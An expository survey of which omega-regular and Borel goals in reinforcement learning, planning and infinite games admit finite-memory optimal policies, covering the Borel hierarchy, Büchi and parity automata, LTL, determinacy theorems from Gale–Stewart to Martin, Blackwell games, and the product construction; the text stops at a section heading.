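# Omega-regular and Borel goals in reinforcement learning and planning: which objectives admit finite-memory optimal policies

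## Goals, policies and memory: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning and planning are branches of artificial intelligence that study agents acting step by step in an environment they only partly control. In planning, the designer computes good behaviour from a model of the environment, while in reinforcement learning the agent improves by trial and error. Most work in both fields scores behaviour with numerical rewards. A second tradition, which grew out of logic and the checking of computer programs, uses yes-or-no goals instead. The agent runs forever, and the whole infinite run either succeeds or fails. Examples of such goals are "the lift answers every call" and "the robot never falls down the stairs".

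In a run that never ends, the agent's history grows without limit, but any real controller has a fixed amount of memory. For some goals, a policy with finite memory is optimal. For others, every optimal policy needs unlimited memory, or no optimal policy exists because every policy can be improved on. Research on which goals admit finite-memory optimal policies has concentrated on omega-regular goals, which a finite automaton can recognise, and on Borel goals, a far larger class that includes practically every goal that comes up in applications.

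The results come from several research communities that use different terms. A policy in reinforcement learning is called a "strategy" in the theory of games, and a goal is called an "objective" or a "winning condition". *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on games that go on forever, uses "strategy" and "policy" as synonyms.

### A robot and two rooms

A robot moves between two rooms, A and B, starting in A. At each step it can *stay* or *move*. Staying always works, while moving works with probability 0.9; otherwise the door jams and the robot remains where it was.

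This is a small finite Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (here the rooms), a set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means the distribution depends only on the current state and action, so a door that has just jammed is no more likely to jam again. The *support* of the MDP is the list of possible transitions without their probabilities. If the door jammed half the time, the support would be the same.

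A history is a sequence of states and actions. It can be finite, such as "A, move, A, move, B", in which the door jammed once, or it can continue forever. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, after every finite history. Since finite histories can have any length, a policy is in general an infinite table. The definition allows odd policies, such as "on every seventh visit to A, stay for as many steps as there have been jams so far".

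To measure memory, Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, split a policy into two functions. One updates the memory when the agent sees the current state, and the other picks the next action from the current state and the memory. A policy is finite-memory if its memory has finitely many possible contents. If there is only one, the policy is memoryless and depends only on the current state. "Always move" is memoryless. "Go to B, then return to A and stay there" takes two memory states, because the robot in A must act differently before and after visiting B. The robot's current room is part of the state, so it doesn't count as memory.

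Some simple rules cannot be implemented with finite memory. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, an essay that models agents as finite machines, gives the example of a rule that outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input so far is a perfect square. The gaps between squares keep growing, so no fixed set of memory states is enough. The essay's general test treats two histories as equivalent if the rule responds identically to every continuation of them. A rule needs only finite memory exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories.

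Policies with infinite memory also differ in how much of the past they record. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, single out policies that use only the current state and the number of steps taken so far. These policies use infinite memory because the step count can grow without bound, although the count records very little about the past.

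### Goals as sets of infinite histories

A goal is the set of infinite histories that count as success. For example, the goal "reach room B" is the set of all infinite histories in which B occurs at least once.

The *cone* of a finite history is the set of all its infinite continuations. After "A, move, A", the robot knows only that its infinite history will lie in the cone of that finite one. The classification of goals starts from cones because they describe what an observer can know about an infinite history after finitely many steps.

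A goal is *open* if it is a union of cones. Whenever the agent succeeds at such a goal, its success is guaranteed after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. "Reach room B" is open because the robot has succeeded once it enters B. A goal is *closed* if its complement is open, so every failure is certain after finitely many steps. "Never enter room B" is closed. The robot may know at step 40 that it has failed, but it cannot know at any step that it has succeeded unless it knows its policy.

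The terms "open" and "closed" have their usual topological sense. In *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues define the distance between two infinite histories as $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length of their longest common prefix, so histories are close if they agree for a long time. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (2022) calls open goals "general reachability" and closed goals "general safety". Reachability is "general" here because the goal can be to reach any set of finite histories, however complicated. For example, "at some moment, have spent equally many steps in each room" is an open goal.

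"Reach room B within ten steps" is both open and closed, because the first ten steps determine whether the goal is met. With finitely many states and actions, the goals that are both open and closed are exactly the bounded-horizon goals, those decided by some fixed deadline.

"Visit room B infinitely often" is neither open nor closed, because after any finite history the robot can still succeed and can still fail. It is, however, a countable intersection of open goals. For each number $n$, the goal "visit B at some step after step $n$" is open, and the robot visits B infinitely often exactly when it meets all of these goals. A *Borel* goal is any goal that one can build from open goals by taking complements and countable unions, as many times as one likes. These operations also produce countable intersections, so "visit room B infinitely often" is Borel.

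Borel goals form a hierarchy based on how many rounds of building they require. Open goals form the class $\Sigma^0_1$ and closed goals the class $\Pi^0_1$. Countable unions of closed goals form $\Sigma^0_2$, which includes "from some point on, stay in A forever". Countable intersections of open goals form $\Pi^0_2$, which includes the counterpart goal "visit B infinitely often". The hierarchy continues through every finite level and into transfinite levels.

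### Automata and temporal logic

Nobody can list an infinite set of infinite histories, so a goal needs a finite description. One such description is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history one symbol at a time. An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects its input when the input ends. Because these histories never end, acceptance has to depend on which states the automaton visits infinitely often.

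An automaton with two states, "last seen: A" and "last seen: B", can track which of rooms A and B a robot visited last. From either state, it moves to the first when it reads the letter A and to the second when it reads B. Only "last seen: B" is an accepting state, and the automaton accepts an infinite history if it enters an accepting state infinitely often. This is a *Büchi automaton*, and it recognises the goal "visit room B infinitely often". A goal is *omega-regular* if some Büchi automaton recognises it.

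The automaton in that definition is deterministic, meaning that each state has only one transition for each letter. This is a limitation because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises "from some point on, stay in A forever". A nondeterministic one can, because it may have several transitions for the same letter and accepts if at least one of the possible runs visits an accepting state infinitely often. But an agent has to act before it can know which run that will be.

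A *parity automaton* removes the difficulty. Each of its transitions has a number, and it accepts a history when the largest number seen infinitely often is even. For example, an automaton with a single state and two loops, numbered 1 for reading A and 2 for reading B, accepts exactly the histories that visit B infinitely often. If the loops are renumbered 0 for A and 1 for B, it accepts exactly the histories that stay in A forever from some point on. Deterministic parity automata recognise exactly the omega-regular goals. Some authors, including Chatterjee and Henzinger, use the smallest number instead of the largest, which changes only the numbering.

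Many of these goals are easier to read when written in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL. LTL goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which was motivated by programs such as operating systems, for which halting is a malfunction. Correctness for such a program has to mean something like "the system eventually grants every request", because there is no final answer to check. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X for "at the next step", U for "until", F for "eventually" and G for "always". "Reach B" becomes F B, "never enter B" becomes G not B, and "visit B infinitely often" becomes G F B, read as "always, eventually B". The requirement that every request is eventually granted becomes G (request implies F grant).

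*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on a classification by Zohar Manna and Pnueli that uses four kinds of requirement. Each requires a property of finite histories to hold for some beginning of the run, for all beginnings, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many. Every LTL goal is a combination of such requirements by "and", "or" and "not". Every LTL goal is also omega-regular, but some omega-regular goals are not expressible in LTL. For example, "be in A at every even-numbered step, and anywhere at the others" has a small automaton but no LTL formula.

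All omega-regular goals are Borel, and they sit low in the Borel hierarchy. *Borel Hierarchy and Omega Context Free Languages* (2011) recounts that Lawrence Landweber proved in 1969 that each is a finite Boolean combination of $\Pi^0_2$ sets, and that the ones inside $\Pi^0_2$ are exactly those recognised by a deterministic Büchi automaton. The whole class therefore lies in $\Sigma^0_3 \cap \Pi^0_3$, which Chatterjee and Henzinger describe as the first two and a half levels. Some goals are not omega-regular even at the lowest level. For example, "At some moment, have spent equally many steps in each room" is open, but no finite automaton recognises it because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

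### Four questions

For a given goal and environment there are four things to ask, and an answer to one often passes for an answer to another.

1. Does success have a probability?
2. Does the problem have a value?
3. Does some policy attain the value?
4. Does some finite-memory policy attain it?

Once the robot has a policy, its future is a random process, and the probability of a cone is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "always move", the cone of "A, move, A, move, B" has probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends these probabilities in exactly one way to all Borel goals. There is no such guarantee for arbitrary sets of infinite histories, which is the main reason for working with Borel goals.

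The *value* is the supremum of the success probabilities over all policies. A policy is *optimal* if its success probability equals the value, and *ε-optimal* if it falls short by at most ε. For one agent in a known MDP, the value always exists because a set of probabilities always has a supremum. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* that, by definition, ε-optimal policies exist for every positive ε.

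When the agent faces an opponent, the best it can guarantee might be less than the level to which the opponent can hold it, and ruling out this gap requires the determinacy theorems. If only the support of the environment is known, a policy's success probability depends on which environment it faces, so there may be no single number to maximise.

Even in the two-room world, there may be no policy that attains the value. Suppose the robot must go to B and return to A in no more time than it took to arrive, so if it first enters B at step $n$, it must be in A again by step $2n$. It has $n$ attempts at the door on the way back, so it fails with probability at least $10^{-n}$. Waiting longer in A before setting out increases $n$ and can make the risk arbitrarily small, so the value is 1. No policy is optimal, because the robot can always improve its chances by waiting another step, but it fails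 if it waits forever.

An optimal policy may also need more memory than any finite machine has. Suppose the goal is to choose *move* at exactly those steps whose number is a perfect square. The robot can do this with certainty, regardless of jams, because the goal concerns only its choices. However, it needs an unbounded counter.

| Goal for the robot, starting in A | Kind of goal | In LTL | Value | Memory states for an optimal policy |
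|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach B | open | F B | 1 | 1 |
| Never enter B | closed | G not B | 1 | 1 |
| Reach B within ten steps | bounded-horizon | B or X B or X X B, and so on up to ten X's | $1 - 10^{-10}$ | 1 |
| Visit B infinitely often | $\Pi^0_2$ | G F B | 1 | 1 |
| Visit B, and from some point on stay in A | $\Sigma^0_2$ | F B and F G A | 1 | 2 |
| Return from B as fast as it got there | open, not omega-regular | none | 1 | no optimal policy |
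| Move at exactly the square-numbered steps | closed, not omega-regular | none | 1 | infinitely many |

Even with a randomized policy, a memoryless robot that should visit B and then settle in A succeeds with probability zero, whereas a robot with two memory states can succeed with certainty. If the memoryless robot leaves A with a fixed positive probability at each step, it never settles there, and if that probability is zero, it never reaches B.

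### Recognising success and achieving it

The automaton needs enough memory to tell successful histories from failed ones, including histories produced by poor policies, whereas the policy needs only enough memory to succeed.

Recognising that a goal has been met can take more memory than achieving it. For "Reach B within ten steps", an automaton must count to ten to recognise success, but the robot can act optimally by always moving, without tracking the time. Aminof and colleagues give an extreme case, a random walk in which the agent has a single action. Each step goes left with probability $p$ and otherwise right, and the goal is that at some moment the left steps outnumber the right ones. No finite automaton can recognise success, because that requires tracking a difference that can grow without bound. But the agent has only one policy, which is memoryless and optimal. It succeeds with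 probability 1 if $p$ is at least one half, and otherwise with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

So a goal that no finite automaton recognises may still have a finite-memory optimal policy. When a finite automaton does recognise the goal, it can serve as the policy's memory. De Giacomo and colleagues pair each state of the MDP with a state of the automaton, and a policy that is memoryless on the pairs is a finite-memory policy for the original MDP. The finite-memory theorem for omega-regular goals uses this idea. The size of a deterministic parity automaton for the goal is then an upper limit on the memory needed, though less is often enough, as the ten-step deadline shows.

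The memory a goal requires also depends on the environment. If a building has two rooms of type A, one that the robot can occupy only before visiting B and one that it can enter only afterwards, then visiting B and settling in a room of type A no longer takes memory, because the robot's position shows whether it has visited B. To get a number that depends only on the goal, Casares and Ohlmann (2025), in *The memory of $\omega$-regular and BC($\Sigma_2^0$) objectives*, take the worst case over all game graphs, on which an agent and an opponent move in turn. They define a goal's memory as the smallest $k$ such that whenever the agent can force success, it can do so with at most $k$ memory states.

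## 1953 to 1998: what Borel goals are guaranteed

Suppose an agent and an opponent take turns choosing moves forever, each seeing all earlier moves, and the agent succeeds if the resulting infinite history lies in the goal. The opponent may be a real adversary, or may represent whatever the designer doesn't know about the environment. A policy for the agent is *winning* if the agent succeeds whatever the opponent does, and a policy for the opponent is winning if the agent fails whatever the agent does. They can't both have winning policies, because playing the two against each other would produce a history that is both in the goal and outside it. But it isn't obvious that the game has a value, because perhaps neither has a winning policy and every policy on either side loses to some reply. A game is *determined* if one of the two has a winning policy.

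In an undetermined game, the agent can guarantee no more than 0 and the opponent can hold it to no less than 1, which is the widest possible gap. The two numbers are equal in a determined game. Mycielski (1992), in *Games with Perfect Information*, adds that if the payoffs take only finitely many values, as with success and failure, both sides of a determined game have optimal policies. For turn-based games without chance, determinacy therefore establishes both that the game has a value and that a policy attains it.

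If a game has a last move, one can find out who wins by working backwards from it, an argument usually credited to Ernst Zermelo (1913). This argument does not work for a game that goes on forever, because there is no last move.

### Open and closed goals

David Gale and F. M. Stewart found a way around this in 1953, in the first published paper on infinite games in general, and proved that every game with an open goal is determined. Martin's *Determinacy of Infinitely Long Games* (2018) gives the proof roughly as follows.

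Suppose the agent has no winning policy from the start. Call a finite history *safe* for the opponent if the agent has no winning policy from there. When it is the agent's turn at a safe history, every move leads to another safe history. Otherwise the agent could win from the earlier history by moving to an unsafe one and following the winning policy from there. When it is the opponent's turn, at least one move leads to a safe history. Otherwise the agent would have a winning policy after each possible move, and these would combine into one winning policy from the earlier history. So the opponent can keep the history safe forever.

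If the agent achieved an open goal, some finite history would already guarantee its success. Any policy would win for the agent from that history, so the history wouldn't be safe. Keeping the history safe is therefore a winning policy for the opponent. The same proof works for closed goals with the roles exchanged.

Only the last step requires the goal to be open, and it can fail for other goals. Suppose the goal is to visit room B infinitely often, and the opponent can permanently lock B at any moment. Every history with B unlocked is safe for the opponent, who can still lock it later. But an opponent who never locks B loses, even though every history along the way is safe.

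An agent that has a winning policy for an open goal can likewise fail by staying forever in histories from which it could still win. One of Martin's exercises avoids this by ranking histories. Histories at which success is already certain get rank 0. A history gets a higher rank if the agent has a move after which every reply leads to a lower rank. If the opponent has infinitely many moves to choose from, some ranks may have to be infinite ordinals, but even those can't decrease forever, so an agent that lowers the rank on every turn must reach 0.

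Both winning policies take the whole finite history as input, and the theorem does not limit the memory they need. No limit could hold for all closed goals, because the goal "move at exactly the square-numbered steps" is closed and requires an unbounded counter.

### An undetermined game

Gale and Stewart also showed that some games are undetermined. The lecture notes *Unbeatable Strategies* construct such a game step by step, for players who choose natural numbers. A policy assigns a move to each of the countably many finite histories, so there are as many policies as real numbers. With the axiom of choice, one can arrange each player's policies in a transfinite list where every policy has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers.

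The construction then goes through both lists together. At each stage it adds to the goal one history that the opponent's next policy allows, and excludes from the goal one history that the agent's next policy allows. It never changes an earlier choice, and an unused history is always available, because each policy allows as many histories as there are real numbers and the earlier stages have used fewer. Every policy of the opponent therefore allows some success and every policy of the agent allows some failure, so neither player has a winning policy.

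Mycielski has a shorter proof, which also shows why such a goal can't be Borel. When the moves are 0 and 1, the histories that a policy allows form a *perfect set*, a nonempty closed set without isolated points. A theorem of Felix Bernstein, which again depends on the axiom of choice, splits the infinite histories into two parts, neither of which contains a perfect set. Either part can serve as the goal, since neither side has a policy that confines the history to one part. If one part were Borel, the other would be too. But at least one of them is uncountable, and every uncountable Borel set contains a perfect set, so neither part can be Borel.

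As Martin remarks, all known proofs that a game with countably many moves can be undetermined use the axiom of choice. These proofs give no rule for telling whether a particular history belongs to the goal.

### From open goals to all Borel goals

It took twenty-two years to get from open goals to all Borel goals. Philip Wolfe made the first advance in 1955, when he proved that for countable unions of closed goals, the class $\Sigma^0_2$, the opponent has a winning policy if the agent has none. For example, "from some point on, stay in A forever" is the union over all $n$ of the closed goals "stay in A from step $n$ on". The opponent wins by making the closed goals impossible one after another, each in finitely many steps, while keeping the history safe.

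The opponent can always rule out the first closed goal while staying in safe histories. The Gale–Stewart theorem guarantees that either the opponent can force this or the agent can prevent it. If the agent could prevent it, then it could keep the goal possible forever against an opponent who stays in safe histories. The agent would then achieve the goal, because the failure of a closed goal becomes certain at some finite step. The agent would also win if the opponent left the safe histories, so it would have a winning policy, which contradicts the assumption that it has none.

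Morton Davis proved in 1964 that every $\Sigma^0_3$ game is determined. All omega-regular goals lie in this class, so their determinacy was known from then on. In 1975 Donald A. Martin proved that every Borel game is determined, whether the set of moves is finite, countable or larger.

In his later book, Martin describes the proof as a reduction to an easier game, where each move consists of an ordinary move plus extra information that commits a player in advance. A player may have to name a set of finite histories within which play will remain, or declare whether the final history will belong to a certain set. Some positions count as immediate losses for one side. The commitments are designed so that finitely many moves always settle who wins, which makes the new goal both open and closed, so the Gale–Stewart theorem applies. (The number of moves needed has no fixed bound, as it would if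 there were finitely many moves to choose from, because there are infinitely many possible commitments.) A winning policy for the enlarged game translates back into one for the original. Martin shows that open goals allow such a reduction, and then works up through the Borel hierarchy.

The extra moves require larger sets. A player who commits to a set of finite histories is choosing a member of the *power set* of the finite histories, which is the set of all sets of finite histories. More complicated goals require repeating the construction on the enlarged game, which brings in sets of sets, then sets of those, and so on into the transfinite. In 1971, before Borel determinacy was proved, Harvey Friedman showed that any proof would have to use such large sets, even for games with countably many moves.

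Writers disagree about what Friedman's result shows. Mycielski writes that Martin's theorem required "the full power of the set theory ZFC", the standard axioms of mathematics. Others say that it needs the axiom of replacement, which guarantees that applying a definable operation to all members of a set yields another set. Leinster (2021), in *Borel Determinacy Does Not Require Replacement*, finds this misleading. Any proof must repeat the power set operation along any countable ordinal, and Martin's proof needs nothing more. The standard axioms without replacement don't guarantee that this is possible, and Friedman found a model of them in which Borel determinacy fails. But replacement also yields much larger sets that play no part in the theorem. Leinster grants that set theorists know all this and objects only to how they put it. The objection seems right, because an axiom guaranteeing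 only that these repeated power sets exist would be enough, and it is far weaker than replacement.

Omega-regular goals lie within $\Sigma^0_3$, and Martin proves determinacy up to that level without the power set axiom and with only a small fragment of replacement. Determinacy proofs first require larger sets at the next level, $\Sigma^0_4$.

### Simultaneous moves and chance

All these theorems assume that the players take turns. If they move at the same time, determinacy in the original sense can fail even for an open goal. *Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) illustrates this with a game in which both players choose a bit in each round, and the agent succeeds if the bits ever match. Neither player has a deterministic policy that guarantees a win, because the opponent can counter any such policy of the agent by always picking the other bit,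 and the agent can counter any such policy of the opponent by matching its first bit. An agent that flips a fair coin in each round matches with probability one half each time, and so succeeds with probability 1 whatever the opponent does.

In 1969 David Blackwell introduced infinite games in which the players move simultaneously each round and then see each other's moves. Blackwell, and later Michael Orkin, Ashok Maitra, William Sudderth and Marco Vervoort, proved that such games have a value for some classes of goals low in the Borel hierarchy. *The determinacy of Blackwell games* (Martin, 1998) extended this to all Borel goals. It associates each Blackwell game with a family of ordinary turn-taking games, whose goals are about as complex as the original one, and derives the value of the Blackwell game from their determinacy, which the 1975 theorem guarantees. Both sides may use randomized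 policies, and "determined" now means that the level the agent can approach equals the level to which the opponent can hold it. Chatterjee and colleagues apply the result to finite-state games in which chance also influences the next state.

This theorem guarantees that a game has a value, but not that an optimal policy exists. In a game that Chatterjee and colleagues call Skirmish, the agent is hiding and wants to run home, while the opponent has a single snowball. In each round the agent hides or runs, and the opponent waits or throws. If the agent runs while the opponent throws, it gets hit and loses. If the agent runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round, it gets home with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, because a throw hits it with probability $\varepsilon$ and uses up the snowball, and if the opponent never throws, the agent eventually runs home. So the value is 1,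 but no policy attains it. If the agent never runs, the opponent can wait forever, and if there is any round in which the agent may run, the opponent can throw in that round.

Reaching home once takes no memory, at least for a policy that is merely close to optimal. Now let the agent return to its hiding place after each visit home, with the opponent holding a new snowball, and let the goal be to visit home infinitely often. If the agent always runs with the same probability, an opponent who always throws will sooner or later hit it. The chance of being hit has to shrink from visit to visit. After $k$ visits home, the agent can run with probability

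$$\varepsilon_k = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{1/2^{k+1}},$$

and the probability of surviving all the throws is then at least $\prod_k (1-\varepsilon_k) = 1-\varepsilon$, because the exponents $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \ldots$ add up to 1. This policy has to count visits without limit. A policy with finite memory has only finitely many running probabilities, so the positive ones can't get arbitrarily small, and no such policy brings the agent near the value. Here is an omega-regular goal in a game with three states, and even approaching the value takes infinite memory. A finite-memory theorem for omega-regular goals can't extend to simultaneous moves.

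### Success probabilities for a single agent

In a single-agent MDP, the value is defined without a determinacy theorem, provided the goal has a probability under every policy, as Borel goals do.

The construction starts from the probability of each cone, which for a randomized policy includes the probabilities of the chosen actions. Extending a history by one step divides its cone into smaller cones whose probabilities add up to that of the original, so every finite union of cones also has a probability.

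Carathéodory's theorem extends these probabilities to all Borel goals, provided that they also add up whenever a cone is a union of infinitely many disjoint cones. With finitely many states and actions, this condition holds automatically because no cone is such a union. If one were, no finite number of the smaller cones would cover it, since they are disjoint. One could then keep extending the history, one step at a time, so that no finite number of them covers the cone of the extended history. The resulting infinite history would lie in the large cone but outside all the smaller ones, which is a contradiction.

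The robot with the jamming door shows how the extension works. Under "always move", it visits B infinitely often with probability 1. It fails if, for some $n$, it stays out of B from step $n$ on. For a given $n$, the door would have to jam every time from then on. The probability of $m$ jams in a row is $0.1^m$, which tends to 0, so this failure has probability 0. There are countably many values of $n$, and a countable union of sets of probability 0 has probability 0, so the robot's total probability of failure is 0. The argument doesn't work for uncountable unions, because each infinite history has probability 0 under this policy but the set of all of them has probability 1.

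The supremum over policies is now well defined, but there may be no policy that attains it, as with the robot that had to return from B as fast as it got there. The existence of best-effort policies depends on the same probabilities. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one.

A goal that isn't a Borel set may have no probability, as Bernstein's goal shows. If the agent picks 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin, every Borel set inside this goal has probability 0, and so does every Borel set inside its complement, so the coin flips don't determine a probability for the goal. More generally, Mycielski shows how to turn any set that lacks a probability under some distribution on the Borel sets into a game in which neither player has a winning strategy.

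Every Borel goal has a probability, but so do some goals that aren't Borel. An *analytic* set is the image of a Borel set under a Borel measurable function. Every Borel set is analytic, but some analytic sets aren't Borel. Suppose the agent's bits spell out a relation on the natural numbers, one pair at a time, and the agent succeeds if the relation is not a well-ordering, which it can ensure by describing an infinite descending chain. This goal is analytic but not Borel. It still has a probability under every policy, because analytic sets are *universally measurable*. As Yu (2019) explains in *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion*, a set is universally measurable if every probability distribution on the Borel sets assigns it a probability once all subsets of probability-0 sets are also given probability 0.

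The standard axioms don't prove that all analytic games are determined. Martin proved it in 1970 using an additional axiom about very large infinite sets, and according to Mycielski, later work showed that this axiom is nearly as weak as possible. So going somewhat beyond Borel goals requires an additional axiom when the agent has an opponent, but not when it acts alone.

### Continuous states and actions

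"Borel" has a different meaning when it describes a state space. A *Borel space* has the same topological structure as a Borel subset of a complete, separable metric space. Examples include the real line and the set of possible positions and speeds of a vehicle. In an MDP with such a state space, the policy can leave the probability of achieving even a very simple goal undefined.

In continuous state spaces, the policy itself must be measurable. Suppose a robot starts at a random point in a corridor and turns left if that point is in a non-measurable set, meaning one that can't be assigned a probability, and right otherwise. Then the event "turn left at the first step" has no probability, even though it depends only on that step. This can't happen with finitely or countably many states, because every set of finite histories is then a countable union of single histories.

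A Borel measurable policy may not exist, although it would be the natural requirement. Yu (2020), in *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces*, allows each state to have its own nonempty set of admissible actions, but the set of admissible state-action pairs can be so complicated that no Borel measurable policy always picks an admissible action. Looking for good actions causes a similar difficulty, because the set of states in which some action keeps the cost below a given level is the projection of a set of state-action pairs onto the states. The projection of a Borel set is always analytic, but it needn't be Borel.

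Universally measurable policies avoid both problems. By the Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem, for any analytic set of state-action pairs, some universally measurable function maps each state that appears in the set to an action paired with it there. An admissible policy therefore exists if the set of admissible pairs is analytic. Any such policy and a starting distribution together determine a unique probability measure on the infinite histories, as in the finite case. A universally measurable rule can also select a best action in each state that has one and a nearly best action in the others.

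These results concern measurability, and finite memory is an additional requirement. Yu studies agents that minimise a long-run average cost, where costs are either nonnegative or subject to a growth condition. In this setting, for every positive ε, there is a universally measurable ε-optimal policy that uses only the starting state, the current state and the number of steps taken. Known counterexamples show that no stronger conclusion holds in general without further assumptions on the MDP.

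## 1962 to 1995: why omega-regular goals need only finite memory

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church considered circuits that receive an endless stream of input bits and respond to each with an output bit. He asked whether, given a requirement that relates the whole input stream to the whole output stream, one can either find a circuit that always meets it or establish that there is none. A circuit has a fixed number of parts, so it can carry out only a finite-memory policy. Whatever supplies the input is in effect an opponent.

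Determinacy guarantees that one side has a winning policy if the requirement is omega-regular, but that policy may depend on the entire history. The rest of the answer to Church's question came from automata theory.

### Removing the guesswork from automata

J. Richard Büchi introduced his automata in 1962 to decide which sentences are true in a logic of the natural numbers. Its formulas can refer to numbers, sets of numbers and the next number, but not to addition. A set of numbers can be written as an infinite sequence of bits, with a 1 at each position that belongs to the set, so a formula about a set describes a goal. Büchi translated each formula into an automaton piece by piece, and the hard part was negation. A nondeterministic automaton accepts if at least one of its runs succeeds, so an automaton for the opposite goal must accept exactly when all of those runs fail. Büchi proved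 that this automaton always exists. If the agent's goal in a game is omega-regular, the opponent's opposite goal is therefore omega-regular too.

An agent that has to act still needs a deterministic automaton. The standard way to build one for finite inputs is to track the set of states that some run could have reached, but this fails for infinite histories. Take the goal "from some point on, stay in A forever" and a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with two states, "unsettled" and "settled", of which only "settled" is accepting. In "unsettled" it can read anything and remain there, and on reading A it may instead switch to "settled". In "settled" it can read only A, so a B ends the run. On the history A, B, A, B, …, the set of reachable states contains "settled" after every A, but each time a different run has reached it, and the next B ends that run. The set doesn't record whether any single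 run has stayed in "settled".

Robert McNaughton solved this in 1966. His construction follows several runs separately, each with a tracker. When two runs reach the same state, their possible futures are identical, so the construction drops the one that started later. A fixed number of trackers is therefore enough. A tracker flashes green when its run makes progress towards acceptance and red when its run ends. The history meets the goal exactly when some tracker flashes green infinitely often and red only finitely often. The example needs only one tracker, which flashes green for A and red for B.

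McNaughton's automaton is deterministic and uses David Muller's acceptance condition, which is a list of sets of states. The automaton accepts if the set of states it visits infinitely often is on the list.

### Finite memory against an opponent

Büchi and Lawrence Landweber answered Church's question in 1969. They proved that in a game on a finite graph with an omega-regular goal, the winner has a winning policy that a finite automaton can carry out, and they showed how to compute it. If the circuit's side wins, this policy is the circuit Church asked for. Otherwise, the side supplying the inputs has a finite-memory policy that defeats every circuit.

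Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington extended the theorem to infinite game graphs in 1982. This required a memory whose size depends only on the goal, because an infinite graph has no finite size to bound it. Casares and Ohlmann point out that some other goals need different amounts of memory on finite and infinite graphs. One of their examples is the goal that a running total of +1s and −1s eventually exceeds every bound.

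Gurevich and Harrington's memory is a list of the goal's symbols, most recent first. Suppose there are three rooms, and success depends only on which of them the robot visits infinitely often. On each visit, the robot moves that room to the front of its list. If it ends up alternating between A and B, C stays in third place and each visit moves a room from second place to the front. In general, if the robot visits k rooms infinitely often, then k is the furthest-back place from which rooms keep moving to the front, and whenever a room moves from there, the first k places hold exactly those rooms. Three rooms have $3! = 6$ orderings, so six memory states are enough whatever the building's layout.

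The same list turns Muller's condition into a parity condition. When a room moves forward from place $k$, the transition gets the number $2k$ if visiting exactly the first $k$ rooms on the list infinitely often satisfies the goal, and $2k-1$ if it doesn't. The history then succeeds exactly when the largest number seen infinitely often is even. Using the states of McNaughton's automaton instead of rooms gives a deterministic parity automaton for any omega-regular goal.

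### Parity games need no memory

A *parity game* is a game on a graph in which each position has a number, and the agent wins if the largest number seen infinitely often is even. (The numbers can be on moves instead, since one can put an extra position in the middle of each move.) In 1991 E. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla, and independently Andrzej Mostowski, proved that the winner of a parity game always has a memoryless winning policy.

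A short proof for finite graphs goes back to later work by McNaughton and Wiesław Zielonka. It uses induction on the number of positions to show that they split into a region where the agent wins and one where the opponent wins, each with a memoryless policy.

Let $d$ be the largest number in the game, and suppose it is even. If it is odd, the same argument works with the players exchanged. Let $T$ be the set of positions from which the agent can force the game to a position numbered $d$. Ranking positions by distance, as for open goals, gives a memoryless policy for reaching $d$ from $T$. From a position outside $T$, the agent has no move into $T$, and the opponent always has a move that avoids it. So the positions outside $T$ form a smaller game, and by induction they split into two regions with memoryless policies.

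If the agent wins everywhere in this smaller game, it also wins everywhere in the full game. Inside $T$ it heads for a position numbered $d$, and outside $T$ it follows its policy for the smaller game. If the history enters $T$ infinitely often, then $d$ occurs infinitely often, and the agent wins because $d$ is even. Otherwise the history eventually stays in the smaller game, where the agent's policy wins.

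Now suppose the opponent wins from some region $R$ of the smaller game. The agent has no moves from $R$ into $T$, so the opponent also wins from $R$ in the full game. The opponent therefore wins, with a memoryless policy, from the larger region of all positions where it can force the game into $R$. Removing this larger region leaves another smaller game, which splits by induction. The agent's winning region there is also winning in the full game, because the opponent has no move from it into the removed part. From the opponent's winning region, the agent may be able to move into the removed part, but it loses there too.

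All the policies in this proof depend only on the current position, and nothing in the proof uses chance. The proof extends to infinite graphs by using transfinite rankings, provided there are finitely many numbers.

### From the product to a finite-memory policy

Suppose the goal has a deterministic parity automaton with $m$ states. Its *product* with a game graph is a graph whose positions are pairs $(s, q)$, where $s$ is a position of the game and $q$ is a state of the automaton. On each move, the automaton reads what happened and updates its state, and the number on its transition becomes the number on the move. The product is a parity game, so the winner has a memoryless winning policy $\pi(s, q)$.

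To use this policy in the original game, the agent runs the automaton as it plays and remembers the current automaton state $q$, which takes $m$ memory states. The automaton's transitions update $q$, and in position $s$ the agent plays $\pi(s, q)$. Because the automaton is deterministic, each history of the original game corresponds to exactly one history of the product, with the same numbers the automaton produces when it reads the original history. The policy therefore wins the original game.

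The Büchi–Landweber theorem follows, as does its extension to infinite graphs, since $m$ depends only on the goal.

The product works the same way for an MDP. The automaton's transitions add no randomness, so corresponding histories have the same probability. The agent can use any policy for the original MDP on the product by ignoring the automaton state, and any policy for the product in the original MDP by computing the automaton state from the history. Both problems therefore have the same value. If a memoryless policy is optimal on the product, the corresponding policy with at most $m$ memory states is optimal in the original MDP.

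### Planning with known probabilities

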